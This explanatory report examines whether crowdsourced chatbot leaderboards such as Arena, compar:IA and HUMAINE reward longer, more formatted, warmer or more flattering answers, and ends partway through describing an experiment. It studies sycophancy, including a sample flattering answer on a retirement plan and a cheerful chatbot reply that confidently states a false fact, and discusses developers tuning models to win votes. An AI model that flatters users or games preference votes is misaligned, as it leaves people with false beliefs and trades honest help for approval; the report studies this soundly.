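# Do crowdsourced AI leaderboards push developers toward flattering models?

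## How does a preference leaderboard turn votes into a ranking?

A preference leaderboard is a public ranking of AI models based on people's choices between pairs of answers. A visitor to the site asks a question, reads two replies without knowing which models wrote them, and picks the better one. The site's operator uses many of these choices to calculate a score for each model. The largest such leaderboard is Arena, at arena.ai, which was called Chatbot Arena from 2023 and later LMArena. Developers cite their Arena scores, and some buyers use the leaderboard to choose a chatbot, so developers have a reason to compete for votes. This competition might make models more useful, but the worry is that it might only make them more pleasing.

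### One battle, step by step

Arena calls a single comparison a battle. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) describes the current procedure. A visitor types a prompt on any subject, and two anonymous models answer it. After the visitor votes, Arena reveals the models' names and draws two new models for the next prompt.

The voter can pick either answer, call a tie, or say that both are bad. Someone who can't decide can keep talking to both models until one seems better. Arena asks only for a comparison and gives voters no scoring sheet. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the founders' paper on their method, explains that so many different people would struggle to apply one consistent standard. In *How It Works*, Arena instructs voters to decide which answer "best fits your needs".

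Hiding the models' names prevents voters from knowingly favouring the chatbot of a company they think highly of. Visitors can also compare two models they choose by name, but according to Arena's *FAQ* those votes don't count toward the ranking. Chiang and colleagues filtered out conversations that mentioned the name of a model or its maker. Even after the vote, the name on the screen may be a code name, because Arena lets developers enter unreleased models.

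### From nine models to 427

Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) published the first ranking in their launch announcement, *Chatbot Arena*, on 3 May 2023, after about a week of voting. The ranking covered nine models and was based on 4,700 votes. Vicuna-13B, a chatbot the same group had built, came first.

In April 2025 the researchers turned the project into a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., which traded as LMArena. McKay, in *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*, put its audience at one million visitors a month. The company shortened its name to Arena in January 2026, and by the end of June it was reporting more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes since the start. It now runs separate boards for images, video, web development and other kinds of work. The text board, which ranks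 models on everyday chat, matters most here. On 22 November 2026 Arena (2026) listed 9.2 million votes and 427 models on that board, with Vicuna-13B in 393rd place.

Other organisations run leaderboards on the same principle. The French government's compar:IA (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026, *compar:IA*) had collected more than 250,000 votes from a mostly French-speaking public by February 2026. Prolific, which recruits paid research participants, runs HUMAINE, where people from chosen demographic groups compare models on several separate qualities. Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, runs SEAL Showdown, where the voters are people who use chatbots on Scale's own platform.

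### The Bradley-Terry model

Counting wins won't produce a fair ranking, because models face different opponents. A model that wins 60% of its battles against weak rivals may be worse than one that wins 45% against strong ones. To account for this, Arena first used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts both players' ratings after every game. By 2024 the team had switched to the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that finds the ratings that best fit all the votes together.

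Each AI model gets a single number for its strength. Call the strengths of two models *b*<sub>A</sub> and *b*<sub>B</sub>. The probability that A wins a vote against B depends only on the difference between them:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{\,b_B - b_A}}$$

Chiang and colleagues write the formula with the constant *e* where this version has 10, which changes the unit of strength and nothing else. A computer then searches for the set of strengths under which the votes that people really cast would have been most probable. To publish the results, Arena multiplies each strength by 400 and adds 1,000, a step it calls "purely cosmetic", so that the numbers look like chess ratings. With *R* for the published rating, the formula becomes:

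$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{\,(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A gap of 400 rating points means the higher-rated model has ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. A gap of 100 points means odds of 10<sup>0.25</sup>, or about 1.78 to one, so the higher-rated model is expected to win 64% of the votes. Conversely, if A beats B in 640 votes out of 1,000 and there are no other data, the best-fitting gap is 100 points.

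| Rating gap | Odds of winning a vote | Share of votes won |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.04 to 1 | 51% |
| 15 | 1.09 to 1 | 52% |
| 26 | 1.16 to 1 | 54% |
| 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.16 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

The method can rank models that have never been compared directly. If A is 100 points above B, and B is 100 above C, then A should win about 76% of votes against C. This assumes that one number can describe a model's strength on every topic and with every voter. In practice, one model may be better at code and another at poetry, and a single rating blends the two according to how often visitors ask about each. Chiang and colleagues accept that the assumption may be false and use error margins that remain valid if it is.

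Chiang and colleagues concentrated Arena's votes on pairs of models with similar strength, where the order was least certain, and then weighted each vote to compensate for the uneven pairing. Their method also allows the result of a battle to be any number from 0 to 1, so a tie can count as half a win for each model.

Only the differences between ratings matter, since adding 500 points to every model would leave the predictions unchanged. A record rating therefore doesn't necessarily mean that users are more satisfied. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) checked this in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, using Arena's public voting records from May 2023 to August 2024. They estimated that a typical model from the end of that period would score about 78% against a typical model from the beginning. Yet voters called both answers bad in 19.4% of battles at the start and 20.6% at the end.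 When the researchers followed pairs of unchanged models, the "both are bad" share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while in 2024 the stronger model of each pair kept winning the same share of the votes that picked a winner. People had raised their standards, but their sense of which answer was better held steady, and the ranking uses that comparison.

### Small gaps at the top

In early September 2026, the top ten models were within 15 points of each other. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly summary of Arena's boards, listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first with 1507 points and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 tenth with 1492. Claude Fable 5 would have beaten Muse Spark 1.1 in about 52% of direct contests.

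By 22 November the scores had spread out a little. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 and the tenth model had 1,501, so the leader should win about 54% of the votes between them. It should win 51% against the second-placed model, which was seven points behind. In the first ranking, in May 2023, the leader was 87 points ahead of the second-placed model and should have won about 62% of the votes between them.

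When models are this close together, a model's rank can change a lot even if its score barely moves. Claude Fable 5 dropped from first in September to sixth in November because five new models had entered above it. Its own score only went from 1507 to 1504, a change well within the margin of error.

Next to each model's rank, Arena publishes a "rank spread", the best and worst places the model could hold given every model's error margin. IT之家's edition of 30 November lists those margins for the top ten. Gemini 4 Carbon had only 4,255 votes and a margin of 10 points either way, so its true place could have been anywhere from first to fourth. The tenth model, Claude Opus 4.7, could have been as high as fourth. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Huang and colleagues that removing a handful of votes can change which model comes first.

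More votes would shrink this kind of error, but they would not remove the effect of a steady lean among voters, because the rating measures whatever voters prefer, including a model's manner. Suppose two models are equally good, but one has a manner that wins over two extra voters in every hundred, so it beats the other 52% to 48%. That is worth about 14 rating points, which would have lifted the tenth-placed model to third in November and to second in September.

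This argument is much weaker for models that are far apart on the board. Their order clearly reflects ability rather than charm, as with a 2026 model and Vicuna-13B, which ranks hundreds of places lower. But at the top, where several companies have models of nearly equal ability, something that sways a few voters in a hundred can decide which model comes first.

### What a vote can reward

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to review a retirement plan, not having noticed that it ignores inflation, and gets two answers. One points out the mistake, and the other calls the plan impressive and says the person is on track.

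The most obvious reason to vote for an answer is its substance, meaning how correct, complete and useful it is. But answers also differ in presentation, including their length and use of headings, bullet points or bold type, and in how they treat the user. An answer can be warm or curt, praise the user's plan or criticise it, and sound more confident than the evidence justifies.

Sycophancy, which belongs under treatment of the user, means agreeing with or praising the user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. Praise isn't sycophantic in itself. If the retirement plan had been sound, "you're on track" would have been correct and kind. Because the plan contains the inflation mistake, the same sentence is sycophantic, and it also makes the substance of the answer wrong, leaving the person with a false belief about their savings.

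Arena's voters judge every quality of an answer with a single click. *Chatbot Arena*, a set of 2024 conference slides by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, illustrates a vote with two sample answers, one annotated "wrong interpretation" and the other "Correct, well organized". The imaginary voter picks the second. That choice is sensible, but the vote doesn't record how much correctness and organisation each contributed to it. Arena tries to separate out the effect of presentation with a statistical adjustment called style control, but treatment of the user is harder to measure than length or bold type.

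No one checks whether the winning answer was true. Chiang and colleagues distinguish benchmarks that compare answers with a known solution from those, like theirs, that rely on human preference. They had good reasons for choosing preference, because fixed tests leak into training data and many requests to chatbots, such as for a wedding speech or advice about a quarrel, have no correct answer. They also found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters, so voters do notice quality.

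Still, voters can only reward the quality they notice. In Chen and colleagues' model of a vote, the voter compares the perceived quality of each answer, which depends partly on how closely the voter looks. People often ask questions because they don't know the answer, so they may miss a confident mistake, and a mistake they miss doesn't count against the model. They also vote within moments of reading, but the person with the retirement plan won't learn which answer was better for twenty years. Hiding the models' names removes the effect of reputation, but it doesn't solve these problems, and voters can still see that an answer is flattering.

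The people who run these leaderboards mostly don't claim to measure more than user preference. The 2024 slides name "human satisfaction" as the ultimate measure. Termignon and colleagues say that compar:IA's ranking reflects which models users prefer over others, and they don't present it as a test of performance on particular tasks. Problems arise if developers treat this record of what people liked as the thing to maximise.

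Whether crowdsourced leaderboards push developers toward flattering models therefore depends on two claims. The first is that voters tend to choose the more flattering of two answers of equal substance, by enough to matter after any statistical correction. The second is that developers shape or select their models to win those votes, enough to change the chatbots people use. Either claim could be true without the other. Voters might prefer flattery while developers ignore the leaderboard, or developers might try hard to raise their rank and find that the way to do it is to be right more often.

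## Do voters reward longer and more heavily formatted answers?

On most of the leaderboards researchers have checked, longer or more heavily formatted answers win more often. Researchers disagree about which feature matters and how much, and on one large leaderboard wordier answers don't win more often. Length and formatting are the easiest parts of an answer's style to study, because a computer can count words and bold phrases. Neither is flattery, but voters who respond to them may also respond to qualities that are harder to count, such as warmth.

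### Arena's estimate in 2024

In the summer of 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked above several models that seemed better in everyday use. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, a blog post from the research group that then ran Arena, tried to explain why. The group added four style features to the Bradley-Terry model: the answer's length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and its numbers of headers, lists and bold phrases. Each feature gets a coefficient, *γ*, which the computer estimates at the same time as the models' ratings. With one feature, the odds become:

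$$\text{odds that A beats B} = 10^{(R_A - R_B)/400} \times e^{\gamma z}$$

Here *z* is how much more of the feature appears in A's answer than in B's. Because the equation also includes the models' ratings, *γ* measures a within-model effect, the link between a feature and winning after accounting for each model's overall strength.

For length, LMSYS divided the difference between the two answers' token counts by their sum. A 20-token gap therefore scores 0.33 when the answers are 40 and 20 tokens long, but only 0.02 when they are 520 and 500. LMSYS then "normalised" this fraction. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reused the method in *RSI Arena* and took "normalised" to mean that one unit of *z* is one standard deviation, a typical-sized difference between two answers.

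On that assumption, Arena's length coefficient of 0.249 multiplies the odds of winning by *e*<sup>0.249</sup>, or 1.28. Between two equally strong models, the longer answer would win 56% of the votes, which is worth 43 rating points. That is more than the gap between first and tenth place on Arena in November 2026. However, a model's answers would have to be longer by one standard deviation in every battle to gain all 43 points, and voters may have changed since 2024.

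Formatting seemed to matter far less than length. The coefficients were 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold, each equivalent to between three and five rating points. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the coefficients rose to 0.111 for lists and 0.056 for bold, showing that much of the apparent preference for lists was linked to length.

Liu (2026) analysed about 98,000 Arena battles and also found that word count was the strongest of eleven style features. The analysis didn't control for model ratings, so part of the measured effect of length may come from better models writing more. Among pairs of models with similar win rates, like those at the top of the leaderboard, the coefficient for word count was 0.14, down from 0.58, and paragraphs and bullet points mattered more.

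### Bold text on the French leaderboard

The most detailed evidence comes from *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), which analysed 137,113 French-language battles among 116 models on compar:IA. It left out ties and measured only the text on the screen when the person voted.

The first analysis covered only formatting. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 19.0% higher odds of winning. The increase was 9.1% for headers, 6.6% for lists and 3.5% for emoji, while code blocks made no detectable difference. A second analysis added length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure, using the 127,092 battles with complete measurements. The increase then fell to 11.0% for bold text and was 8.3% for length, equivalent to about 18 and 14 rating points. For lists, it shrank to 1.7%, too small to distinguish from zero.

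Varied vocabulary had the largest steady effect, though voters can't see it at a glance. Answers with more of it had 16.8% higher odds of winning. The researchers measured variety by sliding a 50-token window along the text and averaging the share of different words inside it, so a window with 40 different words scores 0.8. This score is almost unrelated to an answer's total length. It might reflect livelier prose or more technical and topic-specific words, which would make it partly a sign of substance.

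Bold text helped answers win votes in all fourteen subjects tested, from politics to cooking. It didn't clearly help on translation tasks, where there is little reason to emphasise anything. Code blocks helped on coding questions but hurt on writing tasks, which is some evidence that voters care whether formatting suits the request.

The advantage of bold text was much smaller in longer conversations. In a model that included only formatting, bold raised the odds of winning by 30.1% when the person voted after a single message and by 7.4% when they voted after several. In the joint model, the increase fell from 15.8% to 3.1%. The increase from length fell less, from 10.9% to 7.7%, and that change could be due to chance. One explanation is that bold text makes an answer look organised, and this first impression matters less once the voter has seen both models handle follow-up questions. But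 visitors choose whether to continue, and only about 11% of battles went past the first message. People who continue may have different tasks or may already be harder to impress.

### Why the features are hard to separate

Zilinskas and colleagues estimated the effect of bold text on one leaderboard at 27% when they tested it with no other style feature. The estimate fell to 19% and then 11% as they added other features to the statistical model. Long answers tend to have more lists, headers and bold text, so a calculation that includes only bold also counts the effects of the features that usually come with it.

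A simplified example with two features shows how large this error can be. Suppose voters care a lot about length, with a true coefficient of 0.25, and only slightly about bold, with a true coefficient of 0.05. In a linear model where both features are measured in standard deviations and have a correlation of *ρ*, testing bold by itself gives:

$$\gamma_{\text{bold alone}} = \gamma_{\text{bold}} + \rho \, \gamma_{\text{length}}$$

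If *ρ* is 0.6, bold appears to have a coefficient of 0.20, four times its true value.

Including both features corrects the error on average but makes the estimates less certain. The effects of bold and length can be separated only by using battles in which the two diverge, such as a short answer full of bold text against a long plain one. Such battles are rare if the features nearly always occur together. The variance of each estimate grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *ρ*²), where *ρ* is the correlation between the features. This factor is 1.6 at a correlation of 0.6 and 5.3 at 0.9.

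Collecting more votes makes up for the lost precision, but it doesn't correct for qualities that nobody measured. If complete answers also tend to be long and well organised, the estimated effects of length and bold will include some of the effect of completeness, just as the estimate for bold included some of the effect of length, and no number of votes will show how much.

### A small leaderboard where the order flipped

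Huang and colleagues ran RSI Arena in October 2026 to compare chatbots that ten AI agents had trained from the same base model. The voters were visitors to a website and attendees at COLM, a conference on language models. In the first round, the coefficients were 0.294 for lists, 0.223 for bold and 0.169 for length. This reverses the order Arena found in 2024, but it rests on only 795 votes. The 95% interval for length ran from −0.036 to 0.370, so the votes were compatible both with no effect of length and with an effect larger than Arena's.

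The agents then retrained their models, and a second round of 1,096 votes gave a different order again. The coefficient for length rose to 0.394, and the one for bold fell to about zero. The table uses each leaderboard's coefficients to show how much the odds of winning change when an answer has one standard deviation more of a feature and the other features are held equal.

| Style feature | Arena, 2024 | compar:IA, 2026 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
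|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | +28% | +8% | +18%* | +48% |
| Lists | +3% | +2%* | +34% | +25% |
| Headers | +2% | +7% | −1%* | +12%* |
| Bold | +2% | +11% | +25% | −1%* |

An asterisk marks an estimate that the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. Comparing numbers within a column is safer than comparing them across a row, because compar:IA's researchers used the plain difference between two answers, not the relative difference the others used, and also adjusted for vocabulary and sentence structure. Still, in every column at least one feature clearly wins votes and none clearly loses them. There is much better evidence that voters favour longer or more formatted answers than there is about which of the two they favour.

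In a simpler count, Huang and colleagues found that the longer answer won 72% of the first round's 999 decisive votes between answers of different lengths. It won 57% of the time when the two were nearly the same length and 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. These percentages probably overstate the appeal of length, since some of the weakest models wrote very little. The lowest-rated model wrote answers under 150 characters about a fifth of the time, and answers that short often leave out something the person needed.

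### Why doesn't length win on HUMAINE?

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* (2026) reports the opposite result from 49,383 votes by paid participants in the UK and US. After accounting for model strength, the more verbose answer had slightly lower odds of winning, with an odds ratio of 0.96 per standard deviation, or a loss of about seven rating points. Only about 15% of winning answers were the wordier of the two. In their comments, participants praised some models for being thorough but also complained about their "walls of text".

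Paid participants, who might read more carefully than casual visitors who can vote and leave, also rewarded length in one dataset. In PRISM, a late-2023 dataset, 1,396 crowdworkers scored up to four answers to the same prompt from 1 to 100. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed the scores in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* and found that an extra standard deviation of length was associated with 5.56 more points. Lists and headings were associated with 1.93 more points, and relevance to the prompt, as measured by software, with 3.69 more.

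HUMAINE's conversations are also longer. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) required participants to send at least three messages, and the typical conversation had six turns. Compar:IA's results suggest that longer conversations would weaken the appeal of bold text, but length lost little of its advantage there. In PRISM, the benefit of length was smaller in later turns, at 1.84 points, though people in those turns were comparing two answers from the same model. Longer conversations might therefore explain a weaker effect of length on HUMAINE, but not the absence of one.

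A better explanation is that extra words stop helping once an answer is long enough. When Zilinskas and colleagues split their battles by answer length, an additional standard deviation of length raised the odds of winning by 44.6% among shorter answers and by only 6.3% among longer ones. This fits PRISM, where the median answer was 57 words and length mattered a great deal. The second round of RSI Arena is also suggestive. One model's median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and the model rose more in the standings than any other. Another's fell from 519 tokens to 305, and that model held the same position. Both had been retrained in other ways, so length may not be the reason. If the models on HUMAINE already write long answers, as chatbots in 2026 often do, they may gain little from writing more.

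How Prolific measured verbosity probably matters as well. The company had a language model score features of each conversation, whereas the other researchers counted words or tokens. Two answers almost never have exactly the same number of words, so with a word count and an odds ratio near one, the longer answer would win about half the time. Only 15% of winners were rated wordier, so most pairs must have received the same or nearly the same verbosity score. A language model asked about verbosity may also be reacting to padding rather than length. Prolific interprets its result similarly, saying that long answers win when they are more complete and lose when the extra words are empty.

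HUMAINE's result contradicts the others less directly than it first appears to, because people can dislike padding and still prefer the longer of two answers, particularly when the shorter one is very short. But the result does count against the idea that a developer can keep winning votes just by making answers longer.

### What happens when researchers change the presentation?

All of these figures describe answers as models happened to write them, so the longer or more heavily formatted answers may also have been better. LMSYS acknowledged this problem in 2024 with the example of a reasoning question. An answer that works through the steps is longer than one that doesn't, but voters may prefer it for its reasoning. Similarly, a model that understands a subject well may use formatting to organise its answer more clearly.

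*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a comparison of answers to clinical cases, shows that the winning answers were systematically longer even when they were no better on the qualities that matter for patient safety. Testing whether length or formatting itself changes votes requires deliberately altering it.

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write legal documents at three levels of quality, and the better document was nearly always the longer one. Twelve practising lawyers then returned to pairs they had already judged. The "excellent" document was unchanged, but the model had rewritten the weaker one to be longer than it by about as much as it had been shorter. Across 300 judgments, the excellent document's share of wins fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

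The researchers estimated how much of the original preference went with length. Let *Q* be the excellent document's advantage from everything else, and *L* its advantage from being longer. If reversing the lengths changes only the sign of *L*, then:

$$50 + Q + L = 70.3 \qquad\qquad 50 + Q - L = 43.7$$

This gives 13.3 percentage points for length and 7.0 for everything else, so about two-thirds of the preference for the better document was associated with its length. The result is striking because the judges were experienced lawyers evaluating work in their own profession. But the rewritten documents also had new content, some of which may have been useful analysis. The experiment therefore shows that lengthening a weaker document can make it win, but not that the lawyers were wrong to choose it.

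In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is good evidence that length can persuade people even when it doesn't inform them, but the participants were judging how likely an answer was to be correct, not choosing between two chatbots.

Formatting is easier to isolate than length, because bold text and bullet points can be added without changing a word. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) includes two examples in which an answer lost to a better one, then beat it after the researchers added formatting. The judge was GPT-4, though, so these examples don't establish that people have the same bias.

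Researchers have not yet tested whether votes change when human voters see the same answers with formatting randomly added or removed. LMSYS said in August 2024 that it looked forward to running randomised trials of length and formatting. In September 2026, Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling on leaderboard operators to run controlled tests of presentation. They predict that if formatting affects votes by making an answer's structure easier to see, adding it should change more votes after one message than after several.

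## Do voters reward warmth, flattery and unearned confidence?

Voters do reward these traits, though by less than the raw vote counts suggest. Cheerful answers beat neutral ones on Arena. On HUMAINE, the more flattering answer wins slightly more often, and so does the more confident one, even after accounting for which models are better. Substance counts for about twice as much as flattery. In experiments, though, people seem to mark a chatbot down for disagreeing with them more reliably than they reward it for extra praise.

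### Tone on Arena

By April 2025 LMArena, the company behind Arena, had noticed that new models sounded more emotional than older ones, and it wanted to know whether this won them votes. For *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, it used one of Google's Gemini models to sort the chatbot's tone in each chat into five categories, including "very positive" (extremely enthusiastic and cheerful) and "neutral" (calm and factual). LMArena instructed Gemini to ignore the user's messages and judge only the chatbot's tone.

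Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time and mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Arena suspects that some voters liked the very negative answers because they had asked for abuse, with prompts such as "Roast me".

These percentages are simple counts, so they mix the effect of tone with the strength of the models. LMArena therefore added tone and the number of emoji to its Bradley-Terry model, alongside length, headers, lists and bold text. The table shows the coefficients from this model and from a version without length and formatting.

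| Tone | Votes won against neutral answers | Coefficient | Coefficient without length and formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 64% | +0.029 | +0.042 |
| Positive | 59% | +0.015 | +0.026 |
| Neutral | – | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative | 36% | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative | 54% | −0.003 | +0.001 |

The coefficients imply a much smaller effect than the counts. Winning 64% of votes corresponds to a lead of 98 rating points. If each coefficient applies to a full change of category, a model that switched all its answers from neutral to very positive would gain about 9 points, or 15 in the version without length and formatting. LMArena didn't state the unit. If it is one standard deviation, a full switch would add more, but the gain would be unlikely to come near 98 points. So most of the cheerful answers' advantage probably came from other strengths of the models that wrote them.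 Emoji made almost no difference, with a coefficient of −0.004.

LMArena published a sample answer for each tone. In the very positive example, a user asks which actor had a Doberman called Kirk. The chatbot calls this a delightful question and names James Dean. It adds emoji, a story about the dog riding in Dean's Porsche, and a list of sources.

The answer appears to be false. According to Stars and Letters' *Taking care of James Dean's cat* (2015), Dean's pet when he died in September 1955 was Marcus, a Siamese kitten given to him by Elizabeth Taylor. The night before his last drive, he left Marcus with a friend, along with a note on how to feed him. The dog-products company Bark says Dean had a dog, but describes it as a Border Collie called Tuck. A likelier answer is William Shatner, who played Captain Kirk in *Star Trek*. According to SciFi.Radio's *William Shatner is 345 years old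 today* (2014), he has kept Dobermans for as long as fans have known him.

The very negative sample is correct. A user asked when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and the chatbot replied that this never happened and that the question was nonsense. In the mildly negative sample, the chatbot scolds the user over the wording of a riddle and then gets the riddle wrong. LMArena didn't report how voters judged these answers, and a few examples can't show how tone and accuracy are related. But the riddle illustrates a problem with the win rates, since an answer like that might lose because of its mistake rather than its tone. LMArena acknowledged that positive answers may also be better ones.

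### How HUMAINE measures flattery

A label for tone can't identify sycophancy, because whether praise is deserved depends on what the user wrote, which LMArena had told Gemini to ignore. The best evidence on sycophancy in votes comes from HUMAINE. By June 2026, Prolific had collected 50,769 votes for it that picked a winner, from 23,707 people who compared 51 models.

Participants choose their own subject and send each message to two anonymous models at once, because, Petrova and colleagues explain, two separate conversations could diverge too far to compare. At the end, participants compare the models on task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation flowed, and trust, and pick an overall winner. The task takes about 15 minutes and pays £9 an hour. A language model detects lazy messages, and anyone who gets three warnings is removed, which happened to fewer than 1.6%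 of participants in the first large round.

After people vote, a language model scores the conversations on fourteen features, including sycophancy and how far the answer achieved the user's goal, which Prolific uses as its measure of substance. Prolific then estimates how much each feature changes the odds of winning, using the votes that have scores. The table shows the odds ratios for a one-standard-deviation increase in a feature, with the equivalent in rating points.

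| Feature | Odds ratio, all votes pooled | Odds ratio within models | Rating points within models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance | 1.49 | 1.28 | +43 |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 | +20 |
| Engagement | – | 1.31 | +47 |
| Fit to the user's situation | – | 1.21 | +33 |
| Calibration | – | 0.91 | −16 |

Calibration means expressing as much certainty as the evidence supports, so an odds ratio below one means that the better-calibrated answer slightly loses.

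Prolific also compared wins on substance, where the more effective answer won without being longer or more flattering, with wins on surface, where the less effective answer won and was longer or more flattering. Wins on substance outnumbered wins on surface by 2.49 to 1, making up 71% of the two combined. This is encouraging, but wins on substance include battles where the two answers were equally flattering, so the 71% doesn't measure how often voters choose substance when it conflicts with flattery.

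Engagement has the largest effect in the table, which may explain what Prolific calls the reasoning paradox. The language model gave reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply, top marks for helpfulness, completeness and trustworthiness, yet they ranked in the bottom half. Prolific attributes this to how careful and clinical they seem, while people prefer a reply that "feels alive". Prolific treats engagement as a merit and sycophancy as a fault, and its scores distinguish the two. But a developer who trains a model to seem more interested in the user could easily make it both more engaging and more sycophantic.

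### Pooled and within-model effects

The table gives two odds ratios for sycophancy, and the difference between them matters a lot. Suppose Model A is accurate and warm, Model B is inaccurate and curt, and A wins 75% of their battles. A's answer is nearly always the more flattering one, so the flattering answer would win about 75% of the pooled votes even if voters cared only about accuracy.

Comparing battles between the same two models separates flattery from overall model strength. If model A beats model B 77% of the time when A flatters more than usual and 73% when it flatters less, flattery is associated with a small gain that A's overall strength can't explain. Adding each model's strength to the Bradley-Terry model extends this comparison to all 51 models. On HUMAINE, this adjustment cuts the odds ratio for sycophancy from 1.33 to 1.12. The more flattering of two answers from equally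 strong models therefore wins 53% of the votes, rather than the unadjusted estimate of 57%. The 95% interval for the adjusted ratio is 1.10 to 1.15, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The pooled effect is larger than the within-model effect, and Prolific attributes the difference to weak models that happen to be sycophantic. This seems backwards. Weak models lose often, so if they were the ones that flattered more, the pooled effect would be smaller than the within-model one. For it to be larger, the models that flatter more would have to win more for other reasons. Yet Prolific also reports that the models that rely on flattery rank near the bottom. Either one of these statements is wrong, or something else, such as the choice of which models to pair, produced the gap. The within-model estimate doesn't depend on which explanation is right.

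The 1.12 figure depends on how well a language model can recognise sycophancy. Random scoring errors would make the true effect look smaller than it is, but a consistent error could make it look larger. For example, if the model tends to mistake deserved praise for flattery, some of the 1.12 reflects voters rewarding ordinary kindness. Prolific also checked whether flattering answers were better in other ways. It found almost no correlation between sycophancy and substance (0.04), and adjusting for substance did not change the advantage of sycophancy. That is reassuring, although the same language model scored both.

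Older data show a similar pattern. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,445 requests for advice in three preference datasets that developers use for training. The preferred answers validated the user's feelings or views in 38% of cases, and the rejected ones in 33%. Preferred answers also avoided giving direct guidance slightly more often (58% against 54%), but they were no more likely to accept a doubtful assumption in the user's question. The figures are pooled, so some of the difference may again come from better models being more validating. In one of the three datasets, UltraFeedback, a language model chose the preferred answers.

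### What would flattery be worth on Arena?

An odds ratio of 1.12 converts to rating points like this:

$$400 \times \log_{10}(1.12) \approx 20$$

That gain is larger than the 15-point gap between first and tenth place on Arena in September 2026, so it would have moved the tenth-placed model to the top. In November, when the gap was 26 points, it would have moved the tenth-placed model roughly level with the second. Using the ends of Prolific's interval gives a gain of between 17 and 24 points.

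This calculation depends on three assumptions, some of them generous. First, the model is one standard deviation more flattering than its opponent in every battle, which is a large gap. With half that gap, it would gain about 10 points. Second, its rivals don't copy it, since a model gains nothing from flattery that its opponent matches. Third, the flattery causes the extra wins, which Prolific's data can't prove.

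The calculation also applies a number from one platform to another. HUMAINE's paid participants must send at least three messages, whereas Arena's visitors can vote after a single reply. It isn't clear whether this difference makes flattery more or less effective on Arena. On compar:IA, bold text lost most of its appeal in longer conversations, and if flattery works similarly, it would help a model more on Arena than on HUMAINE. But flattery might need several messages to work, because a model can't give in to an objection until the user has made one.

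A one-standard-deviation increase in substance adds 43 points, so making a chatbot more useful would still win more votes than making it more agreeable if both were equally easy. Making it more agreeable is probably easier, though, because a company can do that by changing the chatbot's instructions, whereas making it more capable can take months of work.

### Do people choose the chatbot that agrees with them?

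Experiments can isolate the effect of flattery because researchers control how flattering each answer is. The experiment most like a leaderboard battle found no preference for flattery. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues wrote 100 questions that expressed an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. A language model rewrote an answer to each question to make it more sycophantic, then rewrote that version to remove the sycophancy, so both versions were the model's rewrites. Three people judged each pair, and the majority chose the sycophantic version about 50% of the time. Language models acting as judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time.

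This result is compatible with HUMAINE's. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so the experiment couldn't have detected an advantage as small as 53% to 47%. The flattery was also crude. In the paper's illustration, the chatbot tells someone who asked about exercise that they are "absolutely right to ask" and calls the question insightful. People may recognize this as flattery and still prefer a chatbot that subtly takes their side. The participants also had to write a reason for each choice, which Arena's voters don't have to do.

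People responded more strongly when they had a conversation of their own. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), a set of five experiments, 500 people had short chats with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The sycophantic chatbot got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the 33% expected from an even split. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. This suggests that people can tell pleasant from useful, and that the wording of the question matters, since they might have chosen differently if asked which advice was better.

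But flattery can also change how people judge quality. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality than a non-sycophantic one's, both when they read about a hypothetical situation and when they talked to the chatbot. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot's ability and integrity more.

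Developers face a choice about whether to make an already agreeable chatbot more agreeable, and none of this establishes what happens when they do. Naveed and Fain (2026) included that comparison in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They tested four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, one was told to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, and two were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. Each of 200 people was assigned one version and discussed three policy questions with it, such as whether a four-day week should become standard.

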